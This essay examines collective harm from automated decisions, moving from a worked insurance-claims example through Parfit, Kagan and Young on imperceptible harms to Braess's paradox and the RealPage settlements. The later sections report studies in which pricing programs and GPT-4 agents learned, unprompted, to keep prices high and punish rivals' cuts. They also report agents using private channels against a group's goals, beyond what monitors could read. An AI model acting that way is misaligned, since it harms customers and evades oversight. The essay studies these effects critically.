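# Collective harm, drift and diffuse accountability in systems of automated decisions

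## Automated decisions, the parties around them, and what "individually correct" means

An automated decision is one that software makes, or that a human approves with little scrutiny, about a person, a price or an action. Insurers use automated decisions to settle claims, banks to screen loan applicants, and public offices to calculate benefits. The software can be a short list of rules that a programmer wrote years ago, or it can be an AI agent, a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and acts through tools or other software.

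People mostly judge automated decisions one at a time. A claimant appeals against one refusal, an auditor pulls one file, or a court hears one case. Collective harm is harm that many decisions produce together, whether or not any one of them does noticeable harm, so checks on single decisions can miss it completely. It is harder to deal with when systems drift, meaning that their behaviour gradually departs from their owners' purpose. Several organisations are also usually involved in each decision, so it is often unclear who should be held accountable for the combined harm.

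### The parties to one small claim

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a street for twenty hours, and a householder claims 250 dollars from her insurer for the food that spoiled in her fridge. An AI agent handles the claim. The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model. The vendor is the company that added instructions, a feed of weather records and a screen for staff, and supplies the finished product to insurers. A vendor may also be the developer, but here they are separate companies. The insurer is the operator, the organisation that uses the product to make decisions. A clerk at the insurer reads the agent's recommendation and clicks "pay" or "refuse". The householder has probably never heard of the developer or the vendor.

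The German insurer Allianz has run something close to this in Australia since July 2025. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that share the work on claims for spoiled food. One plans the workflow, another handles data security, and others check the cover, look up the weather, search for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. The last one writes a summary and passes it to a person, who decides whether to pay. All this takes less than five minutes. Because the person works from a summary that software wrote, whether the decision counts as automated depends on how much of the file they open first. Allianz's pet insurance in Germany is a clearer case. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims were fully automated in 2025.

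Developers, vendors and operators are often separate companies. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of a vendor that repackages Amazon's facial recognition in exam-monitoring software and sells it to universities. The paper calls such an arrangement an algorithmic supply chain, and notes that a company in the chain may know little about companies only one or two steps away.

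The names for these parties vary from one rulebook to another. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the insurer in the example is a "deployer", a body using an AI system under its own authority. A "provider" is anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. That can cover the developer, the vendor, and an insurer that commissions a system and runs it under its own brand. "Operator" is a broader term in the Act, and a table by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists both providers and deployers under it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents calls for organisations to allocate responsibilities to developers, deployers, operators and end users, so there deployers and operators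 are different parties.

The agent itself might also count as a party. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the less its designers specify how to reach the goal, the more directly it affects the world without a human in between, the more it behaves as though it were pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. The claims agent rates fairly high on the missing instructions and the objective. The clerk limits the agent's direct effect, and the agent barely plans beyond the current claim. Chan and colleagues insist that none of this moves moral responsibility from humans to the system. They compare the situation to employment, where an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and nobody concludes from this that the employee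 lacks agency.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Now suppose the agent matches the householder's valid claim to the wrong weather station, finds no storm there and recommends refusal. The clerk has three hundred files to get through that day and approves the refusal in a few seconds.

Responsibility is the relation to an outcome that makes blame, praise or a duty to repair fitting. There are several candidates for it here: the vendor that set up the weather feed, the manager who decided on three hundred files a day, the clerk. (Some philosophers argue that automated systems can cause harms for which no party is responsible although someone seemingly should be, and they call this a responsibility gap.)

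Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Cobbe and colleagues use the word in much the same way. In their account, an actor explains itself to a forum, which deliberates and may then act on what it has heard. For instance, a developer might inform a regulator about its system, and the regulator might issue a penalty or require a design change. In the insurance example, an ombudsman might ask the insurer why it refused the claim. The insurer has to answer even if the vendor made the mistake, and it may not be able to answer well, because the vendor controls the part of the system that went wrong.

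Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. The insurer owes the householder 250 dollars under the policy, whoever was to blame.

These ideas are easy to confuse. In Allianz's account of the Australian system, Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional." If she means liability, this seems wrong, because the customer's contract is with the insurer. If she means blame, she is putting a great deal of it on a person who reads a summary of other agents' work. She may mean only that a person makes the final decision, which is true by the system's design but doesn't settle who should explain a bad decision or pay for it.

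### Four standards for a single decision

A decision is individually correct when it meets the standard by which people judge a single decision. That leaves open which standard, and there are at least four in common use:

1. The decision follows the rule, for example the written terms of the policy.
2. It is the decision that the available evidence best supports.
3. It has the best expected result for the operator.
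4. It is lawful.

A decision can follow the rule and still be wrong on the evidence. Suppose an insurance policy covers spoiled food only if the nearest official weather station recorded a storm, but the storm knocks out the station, so it records nothing. Refusing the claim follows the rule, even though the power company's log and forty claims from the same street all show that there was a storm.

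Judging a decision by the operator's expected result can be even more misleading. Suppose an insurer receives a claim for 250 dollars, the policy plainly covers the loss, and the evidence makes it 90% likely that the claim is genuine. Suppose also that only one refused customer in ten complains, and that each complaint costs the insurer the 250 dollars plus 100 dollars of staff time. Refusing the claim then costs an average of 0.1 × 350 = 35 dollars, compared with 250 dollars for paying it. An insurer that counted only these costs would be right by its own standard to refuse, even though refusing goes against both the evidence and the policy and has a 90% chance of breaking the contract. Counting lost business would change the decision only if each refusal cost the insurer more than 215 dollars in future profit.

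A decision can also fit the evidence but break the law. A fraud model might predict somewhat better if it used customers' ethnic origin, but in many countries an insurer that did this would be discriminating illegally. Allianz lists accuracy, non-discrimination and the lawful use of data as separate principles for its AI systems, which makes sense because a decision can satisfy one and violate another.

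Chan and colleagues quote a standard textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which combines the evidence with the result. Under this definition, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given the evidence of its percepts and its built-in knowledge. The evidence bears on what is probably true, but the choice of action also depends on the performance measure, which somebody has to choose. If the operator chooses it, a perfectly rational agent could still refuse the householder's claim in order to save 215 dollars.

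A decision can meet all four standards and still turn out badly. An insurer that pays a fraudulent claim because the forged receipt was flawless may have followed its rules, weighed the evidence properly, chosen the option with the best expected outcome and obeyed the law. So a statement such as "the system is 99.5% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which decisions counted as correct.

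### From each decision to the total

In some settings, if each decision is correct, the total is acceptable too. A cashier who gives every customer the right change, for example, will end the day with a till that balances.

Let *b* be the benefit of a decision and *c* the harm that the standard counts against it, and suppose the standard passes a decision only when *b* is at least as large as *c*. Then, across all the decisions that pass, the sum of the *b*'s is at least as large as the sum of the *c*'s. But to infer that the real benefits of the whole system outweigh its real harms, people need three further premises, which they usually leave unstated.

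The standard has to count every harm, however small, so that *c* is the whole harm of the decision. If it doesn't, costs too small for anyone to record can pile up into a large one. (Whether it can be wrong to add a harm that nobody would notice is an old problem in moral philosophy, best known from the cases of the British philosopher Derek Parfit.)

It must also be true that no decision changes the effect of another. Otherwise, decisions that are sound alone can be harmful together. One insurer's refusal to cover a house on a flood plain causes some inconvenience, but if every insurer refuses, the owner may be unable to sell. Repeated decisions about one person can interact in the same way, since a fifth refusal in a year can hurt a household far more than the first did.

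The standard must also still match the purpose, so that *b* measures what people originally wanted from the system. If the standard has drifted from the purpose, the system can pass every check while doing harm that the purpose should have ruled out, or while failing the people it was meant for.

The cashier's till satisfies all three. Every cent counts, one customer's change has no effect on the next customer's, and the purpose of giving change stays the same from morning to evening. Automated decisions about people often satisfy none of them. (Even with all three in place, "acceptable" here means only that benefits outweigh harms. Someone who thinks that a gain to one person can't make up for a loss to another will ask for more.)

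### The arithmetic of scale

If software makes ten million decisions a year and applies the policy's terms correctly in 99.5% of them, it makes 50,000 wrong decisions.

Suppose also that each correct decision has a cost of 2 dollars that the standard leaves out, such as five minutes of a claimant's time, valued at 24 dollars an hour, spent photographing and uploading receipts. Across 9,950,000 correct decisions, the uncounted cost is 19.9 million dollars a year, or about 830,000 hours of claimants' time.

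The wrong decisions and the uncounted cost are different problems, because more accurate software reduces only the first. At 99.9% accuracy, the number of wrong decisions falls from 50,000 to 10,000, but the uncounted cost rises slightly, to 19.98 million dollars, because every correct decision adds to it and there are now more of them. To remove that cost, the insurer would have to start counting claimants' time and then change what it asks of them.

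The two also differ in who can find them. A wrongly refused claimant has a grievance, a file number and usually some way to appeal, and the insurer can reverse the decision. The claimant who lost five minutes has nothing to appeal because the decision was right. An auditor who checks a random thousand decisions against the policy will find about five errors and rightly mark the other 995 as correct. Allianz uses dashboards that compare the AI system's outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early. That seems a sensible way to find errors, but it won't reveal a loss that appears in neither the outputs nor the outcomes.

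If all 50,000 errors were refusals of valid 250-dollar claims, claimants would lose 12.5 million dollars, which is less than the uncounted cost. Most people would probably still fix the errors first, because losing 250 dollars can matter to a household in a way that losing five minutes can't. The arithmetic shows only that the uncounted cost is too large to dismiss without an argument.

### Kahn and the Ithaca railway

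Economists knew about this kind of problem long before companies automated claims decisions. In 1966 Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, published an essay called "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His main example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was a passenger railway that served his own town of Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s it was the only reliable way into town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air whenever they could. The railway earned too little to continue and ended the service, which dismayed the same people who had stayed off the trains.

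No traveller had made a mistake. Taking the bus on a fine day was the best choice for that trip, and one ticket more or less made no difference to the railway. But each traveller was deciding only about a single trip, and the railway had only their ticket purchases to go by when deciding whether to run trains at all. Kahn wrote that the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises ..." He argued that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market therefore makes the large decision *X*, which is a hundred times *x*, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for *X*.

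Kahn also proposed a test, which was to ask each resident how much they would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains available. In an invented example, 10,000 residents would each have pledged 50 dollars a year but spent only 30 dollars on tickets, and the line cost 400,000 dollars a year to run. The railway took in 300,000 dollars and closed, although the service was worth 500,000 dollars to the town. If the pledges had come to less than the cost, closing the line would have been the right decision, however much people missed it afterwards. Kahn believed that residents would have pledged more than they spent on tickets, but he based this on introspection, so the example is stronger evidence that such a failure can happen than that it happened in Ithaca.

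In terms of the three premises, the trains disappeared because travellers' choices affected one another. Each bus trip slightly reduced the railway's revenue, and so slightly reduced everyone's chance of having a train to catch in the next snowstorm. Travellers choosing between the bus and the train on a fine day had no reason to consider that effect.

The comparison with automated decisions is inexact, mostly in ways that count against the operator. The people of Ithaca suffered the result of their own small decisions, whereas claimants suffer the result of decisions that an insurer makes about them. No traveller could see what all the others were doing, but an insurer that puts ten million claims a year through one system has all the records, and could add up the claimants' lost minutes if it chose to measure them.

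## Whether an act that makes no noticeable difference can be wrong

An insurer that added up the minutes its claimants lost to its requests could still defend each request. It might argue that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and that asking one claimant for one more photograph makes nobody noticeably worse off. By this argument, the request isn't wrong, and neither is any later one, even the ten-millionth.

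Most people suspect a flaw in this argument, but it's hard to say where it is. Perhaps people can be worse off without noticing, or perhaps a request can be wrong because of the other requests made with it. It may also matter who decided that there should be ten million requests.

### Parfit's torturers

Derek Parfit attacked this kind of argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a case called the Harmless Torturers. In the version he gave in one of his last talks, a thousand torturers each start with one victim and one machine, and each turns the machine's switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but after a thousand turns he is in severe pain for the rest of the day. Then the torturers develop moral doubts and rewire the machines. Each torturer now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim suffers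 exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

If the insurer's argument is sound, the rewiring turned a thousand atrocities into innocent acts without sparing anyone any pain. Parfit thought this was absurd. Philosophers disagree about why, but few have disputed that it is.

Parfit also invented a case with the same structure about helping people, which Nefsky retells in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. Ten thousand men lie in the desert in painful thirst, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which is too little for him to feel any difference. If imperceptible benefits count for nothing, nobody has a reason to add their pint.

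Parfit blamed such conclusions on what he called mistakes in moral mathematics. People ignore small chances of large effects. They also ignore trivial or imperceptible effects on each person, even when an act affects a huge number of people. And they assume that if an act's effects make it right or wrong, only the effects of that particular act can count. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson, 2004) examines this last assumption through Parfit's example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither made a difference. Parfit's answer in 1984 was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

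Parfit also counted it as a mistake to divide the total harm equally among the people who caused it. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) gives an example in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them could have managed it. Equal shares credit each rescuer with five lives, so the fifth could claim to have done better by joining in than by saving one stranger who would otherwise die, even though the fifth rescuer's help saved nobody.

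### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit soon gave up the appeal to sets of acts. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) traces the shift through the printings of the book. In 1984 Parfit thought it better to appeal to what groups do together, but by the 1987 reprint he preferred to appeal to the effects of single acts. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough and unfinished draft, he wrote of his old view that "the mistake was mine", because he now thought that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of sets.

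One of Parfit's arguments uses a story about a torturer's innocent nephew who gets a turn on the machines. The uncle tells him that nobody else is working that day, and that the machines are already half primed because lightning caused a short circuit. If the nephew presses the button, each victim's painful stimulus will rise imperceptibly. The nephew is acting alone if his uncle is telling the truth, and alongside other torturers if he is lying. The effect on the victims is the same in both cases, and Parfit thought the moral objection was too. If he was right, being part of a group can't be what makes pressing the button wrong.

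This means that pain has to be able to get worse without anyone noticing. In the late talk Parfit compared pain to the hour hand of a clock, which nobody sees moving. A volunteer in an experiment might report every five seconds that the pain hasn't got worse, and after a few minutes be in much more pain than at the start. (In the same talk he nonetheless recommended the explanation by sets of acts, because people find it less counterintuitive. He seems to have thought that the other explanation was true and this one was easier to accept.)

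The draft also deals with the two shooters. Parfit distinguishes what is right given all the facts from what is right given what a person has reason to believe. Suppose floodwater is rising and ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. The third gate is plainly the one to close, although one of the other two would certainly save all ten. By the same reasoning, a gunman who has no idea that someone else is about to fire acts wrongly whatever the other gunman does, because he has every reason to think that he is shortening a life.

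Parfit distinguished how bad an act is from how much blame the person who does it deserves. A bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds does something just as bad as a soldier who kills them with a bayonet, but the soldier may show a worse character and deserve more blame. Parfit also did not think that a fixed amount of blame is divided among wrongdoers, so that two murderers would each get half.

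### The purchase that triggers the order

Kagan also wants to judge single acts by their effects, but he finds it hard to believe in an imperceptible increase in pain. He questions how many acts could do harm together if each does none. He thinks that in many cases that seem to fit this description, most of the acts do nothing and one does a great deal of harm.

His main example is buying a chicken, on the assumption that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. The butcher doesn't notice a single sale. He does notice when a crate of 25 has gone, and then he orders another crate, so the farm raises and kills 25 more chickens. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 change nothing. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the order, and the expected effect of the purchase is

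(1/25) × 25 chickens = 1 chicken.

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected harm. If the trigger were every ten-thousandth sale, the customer would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the suffering of 10,000 chickens, so the expected harm would still be the suffering of one chicken. More generally, if *n* acts together do harm *B*, and each is equally likely to be the trigger, each has an expected harm of *B/n*. If the acts together also produce benefits *g*, shared equally among them, and *B* is greater than *g*, then *B/n* is greater than *g/n*, so each act is expected to do more harm than good.

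Kagan admits that most of these bad bets turn out well, since most buyers trigger no harm. He leaves open exactly what it means to condemn an act that probably did no harm. This seems a smaller problem for his view than it sounds, because people also condemn drunk drivers who get home safely.

### Pain without a trigger

It's harder to find a trigger among the Harmless Torturers, but Kagan thinks there must be one. Suppose someone asks the victim after each switch is thrown whether he feels worse than he did at the beginning. He says no after the first switch and yes after the thousandth, so his answer has to change at some switch in between.

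Nefsky argued against this in an earlier reply to Kagan, and her paper on fairness again concludes that nobody can rule out cases where a single act can't make a difference. The problem resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet taking away all of them does, and there may be no particular grain at which the heap ceased to exist. If "in severe pain" is vague in the same way, no switch moves the victim from mild pain to severe pain. His answer may change at the 612th switch because he had to start saying yes somewhere, even though the 612th felt just like the 611th. The chance that one torturer's switch is the trigger would then be zero, so the expected harm from that switch would also be zero and could not show that the torturer acted wrongly.

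How much this matters for automated decisions depends on the harm. Time and money come in exact units, and a claimant who loses five minutes has lost them whether or not she notices. Anxiety, exhaustion and humiliation are much more like Parfit's pain.

### Buffers

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that Kagan's reply fails even where there is a trigger. In his example, Richard prints cheap paper T-shirts in his basement. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so the 18,001st sale would trigger the printing of 5,000 more shirts. For a purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale, and Richard's sales history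 suggests the chance is far lower.

If monthly sales follow a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance that one more purchase pushes the total past the threshold is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect is about one extra shirt for every 16 million purchases. That estimate depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes large jumps in sales extremely unlikely, though a celebrity wearing one of the shirts could cause one. If one month in a hundred is instead a freak month, in which sales could land anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000, the expected effect is about one shirt for every 400 purchases, still far below Kagan's one for one.

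Real supply chains have buffers too. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and many American ranchers respond to a bad market by feeding their cattle less. Budolfson argues that these buffers need only be reliable, not large. The chance that one act triggers a harm depends on how far the system usually is from its next threshold, so a philosopher can't calculate it by dividing one by the number of people involved.

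Norcross, who had defended a version of the chicken argument before Kagan, replies that complicated causal mechanisms don't defeat it, and that even significantly different estimates would justify changing one's behaviour. Whether they would depends on how far the expected harm falls below the average harm. If a buffer cuts the expected harm to a 400th of the average, the argument works only where the average harm is more than 400 times the benefit.

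Some cases have no buffer. Parfit noticed that each pint poured into the water cart adds a drop to every man's share until the cart is full, after which any more spills over. The minutes an insurer takes from its claimants also add up, so Budolfson's objection doesn't apply to them.

### Reasons that don't depend on the difference made

If some acts make no difference, fairness and solidarity are the obvious candidates for a reason against them, but Nefsky argues that neither works as it stands. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, has a rare condition that leaves him with the muscles of a two-year-old, and the car moves no faster when he pushes. It would be odd to tell him to push because everyone should do their share of the work, since his pushing does none of it. Nor would it help to say that people should pour their pints into the cart to show solidarity with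 the thirsty men, since they could do that just as well by wearing a T-shirt with a slogan.

So Nefsky thinks any good answer has to show that the act is useful. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) proposes that an act can be useful without making a difference. Suppose pints of water in the cart would relieve the men, and they may still go on suffering partly because too few people pour. Then each pint poured is part of what relieves them, even if they would have felt the same without it. Once the cart certainly holds enough, the reason to pour disappears. The proposal fits how people think about joining a campaign whose outcome is still open, but it gives little idea of how strong the reason is. Someone with a thirsty child at home could give the pint to the child, who would definitely feel better for it, and it's unclear how much Nefsky's reason would weigh against that.

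The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young took another approach, most fully in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, after her death. Her central example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she spends her savings on a car and then can't pay the three months' rent her new landlord wants as a deposit. She and her children may end up homeless, although everyone she dealt with behaved lawfully and more or less decently. Young called this structural injustice, in which ordinary conduct by many people and institutions puts a whole group at risk of deprivation while others benefit from the same arrangements.

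Young thought looking for culprits in such cases was usually a mistake. Everyone whose actions help to keep the process going shares a duty to change it, which they can do only by organising with others. The duty concerns future action and doesn't imply that anyone is to blame for the past. It is greater for those with more power over the process, those who gain from it, and those who can easily act together. Victims also share the duty, because they have the strongest interest in change. Young kept the ordinary idea of blame for harms that can be traced to a particular wrongdoer.

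In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who had a duty to act last year and did nothing is now to blame for that. Nussbaum seems right, but blaming people for ignoring a duty is compatible with Young's claim that they can have the duty without having done anything wrong first.

### A thousand firms

Suppose that a thousand firms share the same thousand customers, and that each firm's software makes every customer complete one extra 30-second step a year. That makes a million requests a year. If customers' time is worth 24 dollars an hour and each request saves the firm 15 cents, each request costs the customer 20 cents, which is more than the firm saves. Each customer loses a little over eight hours a year, but each firm accounts for only 30 seconds of that.

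For a case like this, Parfit suggested imagining that each act's effects all fall on one person, with the totals and the final distribution unchanged. Each firm would then take a full working day from one customer to save itself 150 dollars, and every customer would still lose one day. A manager would find that hard to defend, and on Parfit's view what the firms actually do is just as bad. Their steps would be acceptable if each saved the firm enough to outweigh the customer's 20 cents, but the small size of a step is irrelevant.

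By Kagan's reasoning, each step has a further expected cost if it can also trigger a larger loss. Suppose that every hundredth request makes a weary customer give up on a valid claim for 250 dollars. Then each request has an expected cost of 2.50 dollars on top of the 20 cents. But if customers don't start giving up until they face 2,000 requests a year, and they face only 1,000, this buffer makes the extra cost close to nothing. No single firm could tell from its own records which of these is true.

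That ignorance makes the firms less blameworthy than a torturer who knows what the other 999 are doing, since each firm sees only its own 30 seconds. Young's account fits well here, because no firm can save customers the lost day alone, but all of them together could, for instance by agreeing on a common form that people fill in once. On Nefsky's account, a firm that drops its step helps even if no customer notices, as long as it's still open whether enough other firms will do the same. If the thousand firms all took the step from the same vendor's default settings, though, they would be much less independent than they look.

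### One operator, one policy

Now suppose that a single operator makes the same million requests because a manager approved one rule. We can judge both the individual decisions and the policy. To judge a decision, we hold everything else fixed and ask whether this request to this customer met the standard that applies to it. To judge the policy, we compare what happens under the rule, over all the cases it covers, with what would happen under a different rule. John Rawls drew a similar distinction in 1955 with the example of punishment, where a judge asks whether this defendant broke the law and a legislator asks whether the law should exist.

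The excuse that "my act makes no difference" can hold for a single decision, but it fails for the policy, because the manager's one choice takes up more than 8,000 hours of customers' time. Most of the objections' force against Kagan is also lost. When one choice covers every purchase, its effect no longer depends on the small chance that a particular purchase is the trigger. Richard's buffer protects a customer who buys one shirt, but a company that started ordering 4,001 a month for its staff would push him over his threshold even in his slowest month. Turning all thousand switches makes the pain worse, even if it is unsettled whether turning one does.

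However, the insurer's original argument was that nobody is noticeably worse off, and whether that is true depends on who bears the burden. If the operator is a bank that adds a 30-second check to every payment, and each of its thousand customers makes a thousand payments a year, each customer loses a working day a year. The argument is false in this case because the policy makes them noticeably worse off.

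If the million requests go to a million different people, nobody loses more than 30 seconds. In a case McMahan describes, a thousand "Inflictors" each give a barely perceptible shock to a thousand victims, and no two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel a tiny pain. Each Inflictor causes as much pain in total as a Harmless Torturer whose shocks are just perceptible, but McMahan thinks the Inflictor's act is much less wrong because it doesn't contribute to anyone's agony. Parfit's test doesn't help here either, because putting all 8,333 hours on one customer would take almost a year of her life, which is a different and arguably much worse distribution of harm.

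Parfit's own argument for counting trivial effects also depends on their accumulating. He noted that if a million people each gave one more minute of life to the same million people, every recipient would gain about two years, so it would be a mistake for each giver to prefer giving one person a single year. This shows why minutes matter when the same people receive many of them, but not that a million minutes spread across a million people matter as much as two years of one person's life. According to a comment under the transcript of a talk Parfit gave late in life, Anders Sandberg asked him afterwards whether it matters morally if Apple laptops boot half a second slower, and Parfit didn't answer. If 100 million people started a laptop once a day, the delay would take up about 580 years of human time every year. Hardly anyone would regard that as equivalent to killing seven people a year,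 but almost any engineer would think the delay was worth fixing.

So triviality is only a partial excuse when one policy imposes a small loss on each of many people. It is a reason to treat the harm as less serious than the total suggests, and perhaps to spend less on preventing it than on sparing one person the loss of a year. But the harm still counts, especially when the manager could remove all of it by changing one rule. Few customers deal with only one organisation, so an operator is probably wrong to assume that the 30 seconds it takes from them are all they lose.

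An operator might try to recover the full excuse by dividing the policy up. Instead of adding 30 seconds in one step, it could release sixty updates that each add half a second, and judge each update separately. Campbell and Torpman's (2024) summary in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* describes the philosopher Säde Hormio's view that in collective cases people should judge patterns of behaviour over time rather than isolated acts. The case for doing so is even stronger when a single operator makes all the updates. Before the rewiring, each of Parfit's torturers turned his switch a thousand times on one victim, who couldn't feel any single turn, and nobody thinks this excused him.

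## Decisions that are sound alone and harmful together

The effects of many automated decisions depend on what other people's software decides. A route is fast only if few other drivers take it, and a shop's price is low only if the shop next door charges more. By contrast, a claimant who spends five minutes photographing receipts for one insurer loses those five minutes whatever other insurers do.

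Harm from such interactions is hard to find by testing one system, because the tester has to hold everything around the system fixed, and the harm comes from how everything else responds.

### A shortcut that lengthens every trip

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and the drive takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order.

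The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a free link between A and B, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. The first to try it gets to work in about 40 minutes, so a navigation app is right to recommend it. Other drivers follow and the narrow roads fill up. Once all 4,000 take the shortcut, each trip takes

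4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Everyone loses 15 minutes, which adds up to 1,000 hours every morning. But no driver can do better by changing route alone. Someone who drives to A and stays on the wide road needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, and so does someone who takes the old route through B. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with every car on it, so it is always faster than a wide one. If the drivers all promised to avoid the shortcut, anyone who broke the promise would save 25 minutes.

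Suppose an auditor checks whether the app gave each driver the fastest route available. All 4,000 recommendations would pass. The auditor would find the problem only by comparing everyone's travel times before and after the link opened, which tests the road network rather than the app.

### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them 6 dollars. At a price of 10 dollars, each shop sells 100 a day and makes a profit of 400 dollars. If one shop cuts its price to 9 dollars and the other doesn't react, the first sells 180 and makes 540 dollars. If the other matches the cut, each sells 105 and makes 315 dollars.

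If a shop cuts its price and its rival takes a day to react, the shop gains 140 dollars on the first day and loses 85 dollars on every later day, so it is behind by the third day. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the gain is only about 6 dollars. Software that predicts this will leave the price at 10 dollars. Neither shop has contacted the other, and each has done what is best for its own profits, but customers pay more than they would if the shops competed.

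This shows that high prices can last, but not that software would find them without help. Emilio Calvano and co-authors tested whether it would in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price is in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table with the result. Two such programs sold competing products and could see only the prices from the previous round. In the basic version of this market, a unit costs 1 to produce, ordinary competition leads to a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

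The programs usually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a single owner could have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in the next round, and then both gradually returned to the high price. So the programs had learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had instructed them to. The share of the extra profit fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

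A typical run took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Firms could train their software in simulations first, but what it learned there might not work against a real competitor's software.

Language models remove much of this difficulty because their training already covers a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices and their own sales and leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet they charged more than the competitive price. Prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining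 profitability than when it included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, and the agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. An operator could write either sentence without expecting it to affect what customers pay.

Evidence from real markets is harder to get. Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024) studied German petrol stations, but had to infer from price patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them seemed to have adopted it, which fits the idea that the harm comes from interaction.

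In more recent work, Mason Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave a group of agents a shared goal and let some of them communicate privately. According to Großmann's summary in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), the private channel could lead agents to pursue conflicting goals at the group's expense, even without any instruction to collude. But agents that discussed colluding didn't always do it, so reading their messages isn't enough to tell whether they colluded.

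### How the RealPage cases stand

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Starting in late 2022, renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest American apartment owners and operators, alleging that landlords shared private data on rents and occupancy through the software and used its recommendations to raise rents above the competitive level. The US Department of Justice filed its own suit in August 2024.

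The federal case against RealPage has ended in a settlement. According to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, a judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported when the parties announced the deal. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out how the software has to change:

- When it recommends a rent, it may not use private data from competing landlords, apart from a narrow exception for buildings with little history of their own.
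- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting one.
- A monitor whom the court appoints checks that RealPage complies.

The renters' case is only partly over. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth 359.9 million dollars with 41 landlords and management companies, all of which deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that legal fees and expenses will leave about 222 million dollars for renters, before administration costs are deducted. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, depending on the local market. On a monthly rent of 1,500 dollars, those percentages come to 30 to 195 dollars.

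The claims against RealPage itself and the remaining landlords continue. The headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, is therefore too strong, though the article quotes a legal expert who calls the settlement "not the final word necessarily". North Carolina was still pursuing its own case when the judge approved the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Neither set of settlements decided whether the allegations were true.

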